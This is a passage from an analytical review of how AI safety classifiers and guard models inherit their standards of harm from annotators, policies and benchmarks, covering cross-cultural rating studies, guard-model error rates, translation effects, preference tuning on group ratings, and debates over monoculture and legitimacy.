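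A language model scored the harm in each scene from 0 to 10, based on a structured description. It did this once without cultural instructions and once in the role of a cultural anthropologist from each region, with notes on that region's history and norms. On the culture-specific prompts, the scores averaged 7.74 when the model played the anthropologist from the matching region and 6.92 when it had no cultural instructions. On the controls, the two averages were practically equal. Jang and colleagues call the 0.82 difference on the culture-specific prompts a selective blind spot.

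A persona might give higher scores simply because its instructions tell it to look for hidden meanings. To test this, the researchers kept the East Asian persona and changed its notes. Its scores averaged 7.67 with the East Asian notes, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes about Europe. These differences are good evidence that the information in the notes mattered.

The effect was less clear with other models on the East Asian prompts. GPT-5.5 scored culture-specific prompts 0.58 higher when it had a persona, but it also scored the controls 0.25 higher, so some of the increase was general strictness. On an older benchmark, the regional personas lowered the scores. A judge without a persona rated requests for health advice 6.8 for harm, while the North American, South Asian and East Asian personas rated them between 3.2 and 4.1. The regions differed from each other by less than a point,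 so most of the drop probably has little to do with culture.

The human checks in CuRSE-Bench thus support the claim that the scenes are harmful somewhere, but the estimated size of the blind spot depends on a model playing people. That is a serious limitation if models do this poorly. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma to rate the DIVE images, and its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.02. When the prompt told it to answer as a member of a particular demographic group, the correlation with that group's ratings rose to 0.23. However, only the prompt that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, so some or even most of the gain may come from that explanation.

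Jang and colleagues used a larger model and gave it much more information, so their personas may well be better. They also describe their judges as a measuring instrument and not a source of truth. The obvious next step is to have people from all six regions rate a sample of the same scenes. If Europeans rated the East Asian scenes about the same way the culture-blind judge did, the blind spot would look much more like a real difference between audiences.

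### Memes and translation

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on hateful memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They reused six existing datasets and kept the original labels, which they consider faithful to each local context. But a meme's local origin doesn't guarantee that local people labelled it. The German set has only 179 memes, and it is doubtful that they are even local in origin. Wang and colleagues credit them to a project whose material, they say, was translated from English sources.

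Their clearest finding is that models generally did worse when the researchers translated the captions. One Arabic meme shows a couple quarrelling, with a caption that literally translates as "You made me hate girls." In colloquial Arabic, this is an exaggerated complaint, a bit like saying that somebody has put you off dating. The English version looks like hatred of women, and a model flagged it as hate speech. Translation can also cause models to miss hateful memes by removing the sarcasm that made them hateful.

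Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a convergence towards Western safety norms. The Arabic case is weaker support for this than it seems, because the translation changed the meaning. Arabic and English speakers might both object to hatred of women and both accept a joke about a quarrel, so their standards may be the same.

They also recommend prompting models in the meme's own language, but without examples, this on average helped two of the six models in their comparison table and hurt the other four. For GPT-4o mini, switching from English to Arabic instructions cut the F1 score on Arabic memes from 0.66 to 0.32. Adding one example for each label, chosen by native speakers, raised the score to 0.72. A few well-chosen local examples seem to help more reliably than local instructions alone.

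### What Dutch people made of the SMID photographs

None of these three benchmarks had people from different countries judge the same images. *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database* (Hopp, Jargow and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by comparing ratings from people in the Netherlands with the original American and Australian ratings for 120 photographs from SMID, the psychology collection behind Q16. The Dutch sample had 586 people, and each photograph received about 22 ratings from them.

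The Dutch participants mostly agreed with the original annotators. On the scale from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), they gave an average of 3.66 to photographs that the original annotators had placed on the moral side and 2.64 to those on the immoral side. These two groups contained 100 photographs, and the other 20 were neutral. Only 12 of the 100 changed sides, and some may have done so by chance. Hopp and colleagues conclude that moral judgments in the Netherlands resemble those in the United States, Australia and Brazil, although the comparison with Brazil concerns short written scenarios rather than photographs.

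This is evidence against the idea that every country needs its own labels for everything, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose photographs that clearly represented one moral value, or none, and the three countries are rich and mostly Western. The Dutch participants were 28 years old on average and 87% White. Similar results from Indonesia or Nigeria, using photographs that people had found hard to judge, would be much more persuasive.

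Groups that broadly agree about right and wrong can still differ in ways that matter to a classifier. Q16 used only photographs with an average rating below 2.5 as examples of inappropriate content. The Dutch average for the immoral photographs was 2.64, so many of them would have missed the cut-off if Q16 had relied on Dutch ratings. Some would have missed it even with the original ratings, because Hopp and colleagues required only an original average below 3.

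The largest differences were probably in what people associated with the pictures. The photographs that Americans and Australians had associated most strongly with degradation mainly showed prostitution and recreational drug use. Dutch participants associated them with it less strongly, and for them only 35% of these photographs still had degradation or its opposite, sanctity, as their main theme. Hopp and colleagues suggest this is because Dutch people are relatively tolerant of both. Unlike the plate of koi, these pictures need no explanation, but people who recognise drug use equally well can still disagree about how bad it is.

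### Nudity, religion and political symbols

The policy annotators and the two guard models agreed on an "unsafe" label for a larger share of the explicit pairs than of the violent or biased ones, perhaps because nudity is relatively easy to recognise. But *Just a strange pic* found that nudity often seemed to outweigh stereotypes and violence in annotators' comments, and suggests asking for a primary and a secondary label. For a generated picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 DIVE annotators gave sexual content as a reason for concern and 18 gave stereotyping. A form that allowed only one answer would have lost about half of this information.

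Whether nudity is acceptable also depends on context. Another prompt was about signs of an early pregnancy, and an annotator objected to both the nudity in the image and the choice of ethnicity. A doctor might accept the nudity but share the other objection. For such images, a team can use one descriptive label for nudity everywhere and let each country or customer decide when nudity is acceptable. Local annotators would add little to the description, but their views would be valuable in setting the rule.

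Viewers may need local knowledge even to describe a religious image. One DIVE prompt, "muslim drinking", is categorised as bias. A viewer has to know that Islam forbids alcohol to see why a picture of a man with a beer might cause offence. People who know this can still disagree about whether the picture insults Muslims, insults Islam, or just shows an ordinary man having a drink. The "bias" category fits an insult to Muslims well but an insult to Islam badly, so a believer's complaint about the latter may be recorded under "other" or not at all.

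CuRSE-Bench has a separate category for religious harm, with 1,297 prompts. The category has no controls because the harm always depends on a particular religion. Separating religious harm makes the offence visible but doesn't settle how an image generator should handle it. A rule against anything that offends believers would also stop members of the same society from criticising or joking about religion, and many of them would object.

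Political symbols are the hardest case, partly because governments help define the harm. They form the largest category in CuRSE-Bench, with 2,545 prompts. The benchmark's European sources include a report by Germany's domestic intelligence service on the symbols of banned organisations. Its East Asian sources include a lexicon of coded terms used to avoid censorship in China, and lists of keywords that trigger censorship on online platforms. A numeric code for a Nazi slogan and a pun that mocks an official can both look innocent to outsiders and get somebody into trouble. But the code expresses hostility to other people, while the pun may harm only the person who posts it.

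Jang and colleagues removed symbols whose meaning was disputed and had native speakers confirm the rest, which should have excluded some cases of this kind. They acknowledge that the line between harmful and contested symbols is most fragile for political and religious content. A native speaker who confirms that a symbol is harmful may mean that it hurts people or that displaying it is dangerous. If the label records only "harmful in East Asia", an image generator trained on it could apply a censor's rule to users everywhere.

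## Tests of what inherited labels do to classifiers and tuned models

If a classifier imitates its annotators, guard models trained under different rules should make different mistakes on the same items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Roughly half the items were labeled harmful in their source datasets. Hu excluded the dataset on everyday morality from the comparison because guard models aren't meant to judge that.

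| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The guard models differ far more in what they miss than in what they wrongly flag. WildGuard and Aegis probably have an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. The general-purpose models' average false-positive rate is misleading because Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the benign items. Without it, the average would be about 23%, still higher than the rate for any guard model.

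### Errors and conflicts between taxonomies

ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four. If an annotator marked an answer harmful because it gave out somebody's home address, ShieldGemma may be applying its own policy correctly when it passes that answer. An operator who needs to block such answers has still chosen the wrong guard model, but retraining it on more examples of hate speech wouldn't help.

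Other classifications are wrong under any reasonable taxonomy. Two of the general-purpose models flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Another did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under one common policy. Their agreement with the datasets' labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from Aegis it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The lower Aegis scores reflect only four or five disputed items, so they are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if NVIDIA's annotators had applied a different standard from the one the two models share.

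Hu's results also allow a rough comparison of models before and after safety training. *AprielGuard* notes that Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1 8B and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and Hu tested general-purpose versions of both base models. Averaged over the same six datasets, Llama 3.1 8B missed about 9% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Gemma 2 missed about 8%, while ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both companies' safety training seems to have made their models much more permissive outside the harms they chose to cover. The comparison is rough because the guard models used their own prompt formats, and format can greatly affect miss rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2's miss rate on the WildGuard items rose from 12% to 30%.

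Image guards show a similar conflict. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested QwenGuard, a guard model trained on LlavaGuard's data, on UnsafeBench's categories. Its F1 was 74.2 for shocking pictures but 12.2 for political ones and 3.7 for spam. Its overall score was 43.6, lower than three of the four general-purpose models in the comparison. LlavaGuard's categories cover things like violence and cruelty to animals, so the low spam score is probably due more to the taxonomy than to any inability to recognise spam.

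Matching the taxonomies doesn't always help, though. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a paper on AI companions, tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,391 dialogues labelled under 13 categories. The model's accuracy was 73.1% with its own policy and 73.0% with the dataset's. A guard model trained for those categories reached 73.5%. A model that labelled every dialogue safe would have scored 69.8%, because 971 of them are safe. Conflicting categories therefore can't have been the main difficulty.

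### The same prompt in ten languages

Translating prompts is a cleaner way to find real errors, because a prompt with the same meaning should get the same verdict in every language. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) tested five classifiers (OpenAI's moderation service, a small Llama Guard 3, two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian, and ShieldGemma) on four datasets covering 18 languages. All five detected harm much better in some languages than in others.

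One of the datasets, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. The smaller Granite Guardian model labelled a question about the best way to set someone on fire as harmful in English, but as safe in Bengali, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese. In four languages, it also labelled as safe a question about how to make a train crash. Differences in taxonomy cannot explain these results, and the Granite models were the best of the five. Vajjala believes that the developers trained all the models on English labels, so the models had to apply what they learned to other languages.

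The test sets also contain faulty labels. MultiJail labels "What are the duties of a good wife?" and a question about who is getting married as harmful, so a classifier that sensibly calls them safe is marked wrong. Some of MultiJail's prompts come from Anthropic's red-team data, in which a harmless opening question could lead to something worse. The label may have fit the whole conversation but not the question alone. Vajjala found these mislabeled questions in a brief reading of the data and doesn't estimate how common they are. They can't explain the differences between languages, since every translation has the same label, but they make the overall scores less reliable.

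Vajjala's test with safe prompts covered only the two Granite models, so the paper goes too far when it also concludes that all the models flag harm too readily. In Hu's English data, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flagged harm too rarely.

One remedy is to translate the training data. *PolyGuard* (2025) used language models to translate WildGuardMix and trained a guard model for 17 languages. But GPT-4 wrote most of the labels in WildGuardMix's training set from English text, so the translations apply one English-language standard to all 17 languages. Translation should still help with questions about setting people on fire, but the English standard matters much more for a joke or insult whose meaning changes in translation.

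### Tuning one model on different people's ratings

Guard models differ in their data, design and prompts as well as their labels. A stricter test would tune the same model separately on two groups' ratings of the same material and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

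The researchers took prompts about gender from existing datasets, including BeaverTails, and had an uncensored language model answer them. Each participant rated five of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and "emotional awareness" (recognising and considering the user's feelings). The researchers tuned seven models, of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of two groups. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred one of two responses, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers.

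| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences, about five, five and three percentage points, are statistically significant. They also fit the ratings, since women had rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text. Tuning on one group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and tuning on one group's emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

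Choosing whose ratings to tune on has a small effect compared with tuning at all. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined the ratings also mattered more than whose ratings they used.

| How the team handled several ratings of one response | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
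|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment can't separate the value of minority opinions from the value of having more ratings. Participants disagreed about some 85% of the responses, so the last rule discarded most of the training data, while the first rule kept about three ratings per response. The comparison between averaging and using the first rating is fairer, since both give one rating per response, and averaging did clearly better. But an average of three ratings would be less noisy than a single rating even if everybody held the same views.

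The differences between groups are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. The seven models agreed, but they all learned from the same ratings, so testing more models can't show whether another sample of women and men would have produced the same gap. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison with White participants used at most 690 ratings per group for each quality. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applies its own standard for emotional awareness, which may be closer to what liberals mean by the term.

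Hardly any other experiment tests this so directly. Balagopalan and colleagues provide similar evidence, but about question wording rather than groups, by training classifiers on answers to different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) expanded the DICES prompts to 43,050 items, but had three language models rate them instead of people. The high agreement they report (an intraclass correlation of 0.87) shows that the models' ratings were consistent, not how human groups would rate the items or what tuning on their ratings would do. The causal evidence for tuned language models therefore comes almost entirely from one experiment on one topic, with participants from two countries and fairly small models.

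### Writing the standard down

Some newer guard models seem to avoid inherited norms altogether because they read a policy every time they classify something. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025. The operator supplies the policy and the content, and the model reasons in writing about how the policy applies before giving a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells operators that their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds guide the verdict.

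The operator thus writes the norm, although OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets it. Labels are also still useful. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

In OpenAI's internal test, the larger model was given several policies at once and got every verdict right for 46.3% of the texts. The general model it was built on did so for 32.5%, which shows that the extra training helped. A single mistake on any policy counts as failure, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher than 46.3%. With ten policies and independent mistakes, for example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%.

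A guard model that reads a policy can't be benchmarked until someone writes the policy. The testers wrote their own policies for Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. Their policy for gpt-oss-safeguard forbids requests for help with "physical harm to people or animals", which, read literally, includes a request for advice on slaughtering a sheep at home. Their shorter instructions for Granite Guardian mention violence but not animals, so the same request might pass.

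Each score therefore depends on how well the wording of the testers' policy matches the benchmark annotators' judgments. ServiceNow's researchers also needed a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used their own taxonomy, so a difference between the two published scores could come entirely from the policies. Even OpenAI had to adjust one of its current policies before testing the model on its own 2022 moderation dataset, because OpenAI's rules had changed since the data was labeled.

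### When the policy departs from the training

A guard model may give the right answers while relying little on the policy in its prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 models used as safety judges, three of them built specifically for safety. Removing the ordinary safety policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, presumably because the models had learned a similar policy in training. High accuracy under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that a model is applying the policy as written.

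The researchers then changed the rules. Under one new policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did.

Misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty. When the researchers kept the definitions but had the models sort prompts into classes "1" and "2" without mentioning safety, the number of changed verdicts more than doubled. Under a deliberately absurd policy that banned only ball sports, most models classified everything correctly. However, Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did poorly, and Claude models misclassified 15% to 45% of the harmful prompts that the policy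 allowed.

This is the best evidence so far that a standard learned in training can override a written one. A developer may want a guard model to resist an instruction to treat self-harm as safe, since an attacker could write the same instruction. But the model would also resist an unusual policy that a hospital or newspaper had good reasons to adopt, and the organization might not notice.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found a different failure, in which a model still flags a conversation after the rule it broke is removed from the operator's policy. They deleted only that rule and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did in 82% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, when it reasoned step by step, and in 64% when it did not. For DynaGuard, a larger model built to read policies, the verdict changed in 36% of cases. Some of the difference may arise because Qwen3-4B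 tends to miss violations. Without step-by-step reasoning, it found far fewer of them than DynaGuard did under the full policy.

DynaGuard seems to have matched the conversations to the wrong remaining rules, rather than applying norms from its training labels. When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all the models mostly answered "safe". Reordering the rules without changing their meaning also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

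Longer policies make reading errors more likely. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could name exactly the rules that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and 35.3% when rules could modify each other. Its success rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the rules in an invented vocabulary. The policies average about 20 rules, so even 97% accuracy on each rule would produce a score of about 54%. The fall to 12.9% matters more because it suggests that models rely on familiar ideas of harm, although an invented vocabulary is also harder to read.

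Piao and colleagues had people label the same pictures under five policies. People labeled none of the pictures unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. The researchers report that image guard models tuned under one policy do much worse under the others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores such tests more strictly. It gives a model credit only if the model judges the same picture correctly under two policies that require opposite verdicts, so a model that flags everything would score zero.

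Training on more policies helps, but perhaps only with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one benchmark's training set to its training data, and its model's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark but hardly changed on two others.

### Labels and principles applied by models

Guard models that read a policy still have to learn from examples, and many of those examples are old. Li, Zhao and Xiao trained a guard model on 40,000 items that include material from BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0, SALAD-Bench and ToxicChat. They turned each dataset's categories into short policy rules and paired them with the existing labels. They then gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, the correct verdict for each item and had it write the reasoning.

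A short rule leaves out most of the BeaverTails handbook, including its line about demonstrations. The guard model could therefore learn from the old labels that a rule against incitement covers a peaceful march. An operator who later wrote such a rule could not tell from its text that the model applied it this way. Testing the model on a few dozen prompts about lawful protests would show whether this happens.

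When another model writes the labels, a dataset's builders have less direct control over the standard those labels apply. In WildGuardTrain, that standard presumably comes largely from OpenAI's training of GPT-4. ServiceNow's researchers kept more control over AprielGuard's labels by choosing the categories themselves, but the models still determined what kinds of examples each category contained. ServiceNow's models also wrote an explanation for each label, and the team checked that the explanation matched the label. This check catches inconsistent explanations but can't show whether the label itself is right.

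Some developers write down principles for the chatbot itself. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written constitution, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. These judgments replace human labels of harm. The company's staff choose the principles, and the model interprets them in each case. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses people's disagreements. That is true, but outsiders can read and criticise a published constitution, unlike the unwritten habits of 70 annotators.

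The ball-sports test shows that Claude models have a standard of harm that is hard to switch off, but not whether that standard comes from a constitution, human feedback, or pretraining text. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model under different constitutions and test both on the same prompts.

### How much carries over to closed models

The evidence that models resist unusual policies includes direct tests of closed models. Alloula and colleagues tested GPT and Claude models, and GPT-5.5 performed best in *SafePyramid*. Companies have since released newer models, which may follow policies better.

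The evidence about where labels come from applies much less well to gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's technical report, grading models check whether answers are unsafe under OpenAI's own policies. The report compares the guard model's verdicts with a "golden set" of labels, but doesn't identify the people or models that produced those labels, or how often they disagreed. Outsiders therefore can't trace a particular verdict to an annotator, as they sometimes can with BeaverTails or SMID. If the same policies also guided the model's training, a high score would show that the model is consistent with OpenAI's rules, much as a low Perspective score shows that a model trained on Perspective-filtered text is consistent with Perspective.

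It is also uncertain how far the experiment by Ali and colleagues applies to the leading models. Companies tune these models on human preferences too, so the choice of annotators could matter in the same way. But a company that gives its annotators a detailed policy should see smaller differences between groups than researchers who ask people for their own views. A developer could measure any remaining difference by tuning two copies of a model, each on ratings from a different group, with both groups following the same policy.

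## Whether a few sources of norms should worry alignment researchers

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. If many systems take their standard of harm from a few sources, this could matter to alignment researchers for two reasons. The systems may all make the same mistakes, which researchers can test for. A few people may also end up deciding what everyone else can say or see, and testing can't settle whether that is acceptable. It is uncertain how concentrated the norms are, since datasets often share prompts or categories without sharing verdicts.

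### Five filters

The worry about errors comes largely from work on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term to systems that share only components, such as training data. This wider sense fits safety classifiers better, because companies often run different classifiers trained on overlapping data.

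Suppose five websites each run a filter that wrongly rejects a harmless text with probability 0.1. If the filters err independently, all five reject the same text with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies of one filter, they all reject the same texts, so one harmless text in ten can't appear on any of the five sites. The copies are just as accurate, and the average harmless text gets 0.5 wrong rejections in both cases.

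Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the five filters are separate but were trained on labels that share a flaw, so they all reject the same 1% of harmless texts, perhaps those in a particular dialect. Each filter independently rejects each remaining harmless text with probability 1/11, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%.

| Filters | All five reject a harmless text | At least one rejects it |
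|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| Separate, with a common flaw | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Copies of one filter | 1 in 10 | 10% |

The common flaw accounts for only a tenth of each filter's errors, yet it makes rejection by all five a thousand times as likely.

The last column matters when a text has to pass every filter, as when a developer cleans training data in five stages. Five independent filters would wrongly remove 41% of the harmless texts, while five copies of one filter would remove only 10%. But copies also let through more harmful texts. If each filter misses a harmful text with probability 0.1, five independent filters let through one in 100,000, while five copies let through one in ten. Adding filters therefore gives little extra protection if they all learned the same mistakes.

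Bommasani and colleagues measure this kind of coincidence with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

In the table, $H$ is 1 for the independent filters, about 1,000 for those with a common flaw, and 10,000 for the copies.

They tested whether sharing data raises $H$ by training some sets of classifiers on the same people's records and others on different people's records from the same source. The classifiers predicted outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Sharing records generally raised $H$, though not in every setting. Average error rates stayed nearly the same, so an ordinary comparison of accuracy would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups might have missed it too, because failures coincided more for individuals than for groups.

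Sharing a model had mixed effects. Among classifiers that detected earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, those built on CLIP, the model underneath Q16, had a lower $H$ than those trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Among the classifiers built on CLIP, $H$ was higher when the researchers left CLIP unchanged, as Q16's developers did.

None of these experiments had several safety classifiers judge the same texts. Hu's test of four guard models could provide a first estimate of how often classifiers make the same mistakes. If the four erred independently at the rates Hu found, they would all flag the same harmless item only about once in 22,000 cases, so even two or three such items among the 600 or so in the test would suggest that their errors aren't independent. Shared labels wouldn't necessarily be the cause, since unrelated systems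 can misjudge the same confusing item. To isolate the effect of labels, researchers would have to train some sets of classifiers on one group's labels and others on several groups' labels for the same texts.

### What carries over from hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is about the quality of decisions, not about people whom every firm rejects. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets that ranking's second choice, whereas its own ranking might have put a different good candidate first. The result depends on the firms competing for the same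 people, so it doesn't apply directly to filters, because two websites can publish the same text.

Raghavan has since co-written a sceptical reply to the monoculture argument, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing changes who is left out but not how many. This is convincing for jobs, but a website has no fixed number of posts to accept and rejects whatever scores above a threshold. Hedden and Raghavan concede that with fixed thresholds, varied algorithms give a person a better chance of being accepted somewhere, and that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where one person can win every prize, as with film awards. Safety filters resemble film awards in that every site can accept the same post, so their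 main objection doesn't remove the worry about exclusion.

Two of their other points do apply to filters. The first is that people share biases and algorithms share data, so five separately built filters are unlikely to be fully independent. The realistic alternative to copies of one filter is therefore the middle row of the table or something worse. The second is that a shared system can combine many judgments. In their simulations, firms that used the average of everyone's estimates hired better people than firms that used separate estimates, which did better than firms that shared a single estimate. A common classifier trained on many groups' labels could similarly beat several narrow ones, but someone would first have to collect those labels.

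*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. This is somewhat reassuring about average results, but the average can be good even when every employer rejects the same few people.

### Norms that nobody agreed to

A classifier could be perfectly accurate and still lack legitimacy, because the people who live under its norms had no say in them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the philosophical basis for this objection. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone won't bring them all to agree. A developer who builds a powerful system on a single moral doctrine therefore imposes it on others, even if the doctrine is true. Gabriel thinks voting and public discussion can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone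 can't.

The objection assumes that the norm binds people. A newspaper's comment policy binds only those who want to comment there, and someone who dislikes one chatbot's rules can use another. But switching helps little if the other chatbot learned the same rules. When norms come from only a few sources, a private editorial choice therefore becomes more like a public rule. Gabriel similarly suggests that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI but may be needed for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale.

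The premise that people had no say is clearly true of BeaverTails, whose labels came from about 70 annotators following a research group's handbook. It would still be true with more annotators, because they are paid workers whom nobody chose as representatives, and they can hardly know where their labels will end up.

People may not need a say in every standard. They live under many technical standards they never voted on, and mostly accept them if somebody is answerable for the results. Copied labels also make it hard to hold anyone answerable. A person whose post is blocked by a classifier trained partly on BeaverTails can complain to the website, but the website may not know where the rule came from, and the Peking University group has no control over the website. This lack of accountability seems a more serious problem than the small number of annotators.

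To support the argument from legitimacy, researchers would need to show that people encounter the same standard everywhere and would reject it if they understood it. They could show users the BeaverTails rule about demonstrations, with examples of what it blocks, and ask whether they accept it. They should ask again after the rule has applied to those users for a while, since Gabriel counts a consensus as stable only if people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

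### Mistakes that a shared standard hides

A classifier trained and tested on the same labels is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes, as happened with Perspective. Researchers also have a reason to keep using a popular tool despite its faults. Benchmarks adopted Perspective, later studies used it so their results would be comparable, and each new study gave other researchers another reason to use it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became the standard this way, not necessarily because it was the most valid tool.

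They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. Two studies that used Perspective on long comments could therefore have agreed perfectly even though the text past that limit was never scored. Comparing scores with independent labels is a much better way to find such faults. When other researchers compared Perspective with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold they used.

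Hedden and Raghavan describe a related problem, which they consider perhaps the best objection to monoculture. In their example, people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, everybody who sees that record may abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. A filter can cause the same problem. If it removes harmless texts in some dialect and nobody reads the rejected texts, nobody learns that they were harmless.

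A fairly cheap remedy is to send a small random sample of rejected texts to human reviewers. A shared standard also has an advantage here, because a single algorithm may be easier to check for bias than the combined effects of many, as Hedden and Raghavan note. Researchers knew so much about Perspective's faults partly because so many of them had used it.

The argument that a shared standard hides mistakes is strongest when every test comes from the same source as the training labels. Researchers could measure the problem by having new annotators relabel a random sample of a popular benchmark using separately written rules. If few labels changed, the worry would be much weaker for that benchmark.

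### The case for common standards

If every company tested its models on its own labels, we couldn't tell whether a model with a 98% safety rate at one company was safer than a model with a 95% rate at another. This is a good reason to use common tests, but companies can train on different labels and still report results on the same benchmarks. They could also report results under two or three very different published standards, which would show whether a model's rank depends on the standard.

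A second defence is that people agree about the gravest harms and disagree mainly about borderline cases. Gabriel offers some support for this, reporting that many theorists see common ground in human rights, including protection from physical violence, and that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. People can support the same right for different reasons, such as a belief that human life is sacred or that rights promote welfare.

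Gabriel also explains why this agreement may be limited. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but cover few decisions, while rights to goods such as health care cover more but have less support. Broad principles can also hide disagreement. A 2019 review he cites found that 84 sets of AI ethics principles converged on five ideas, including fairness and avoiding harm, but that people meant very different things by them. Companies and richer countries had produced a disproportionate share of the documents.

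The evidence on labels is consistent with people agreeing about the worst cases, but it doesn't measure that agreement well. Several of the experiments used items chosen because they were disputed, so the results overstate how often people disagree about ordinary ones. A better test would be to have people in many countries rate items ranging from mild rudeness to instructions for mass murder, and check whether agreement rises with severity.

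Disagreement over borderline messages could still matter. Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day and 2% of them are borderline. Its choice of standard affects 200,000 messages a day. Some of them may be trivial, but a rule about peaceful protest has more serious effects than a rule about manners.

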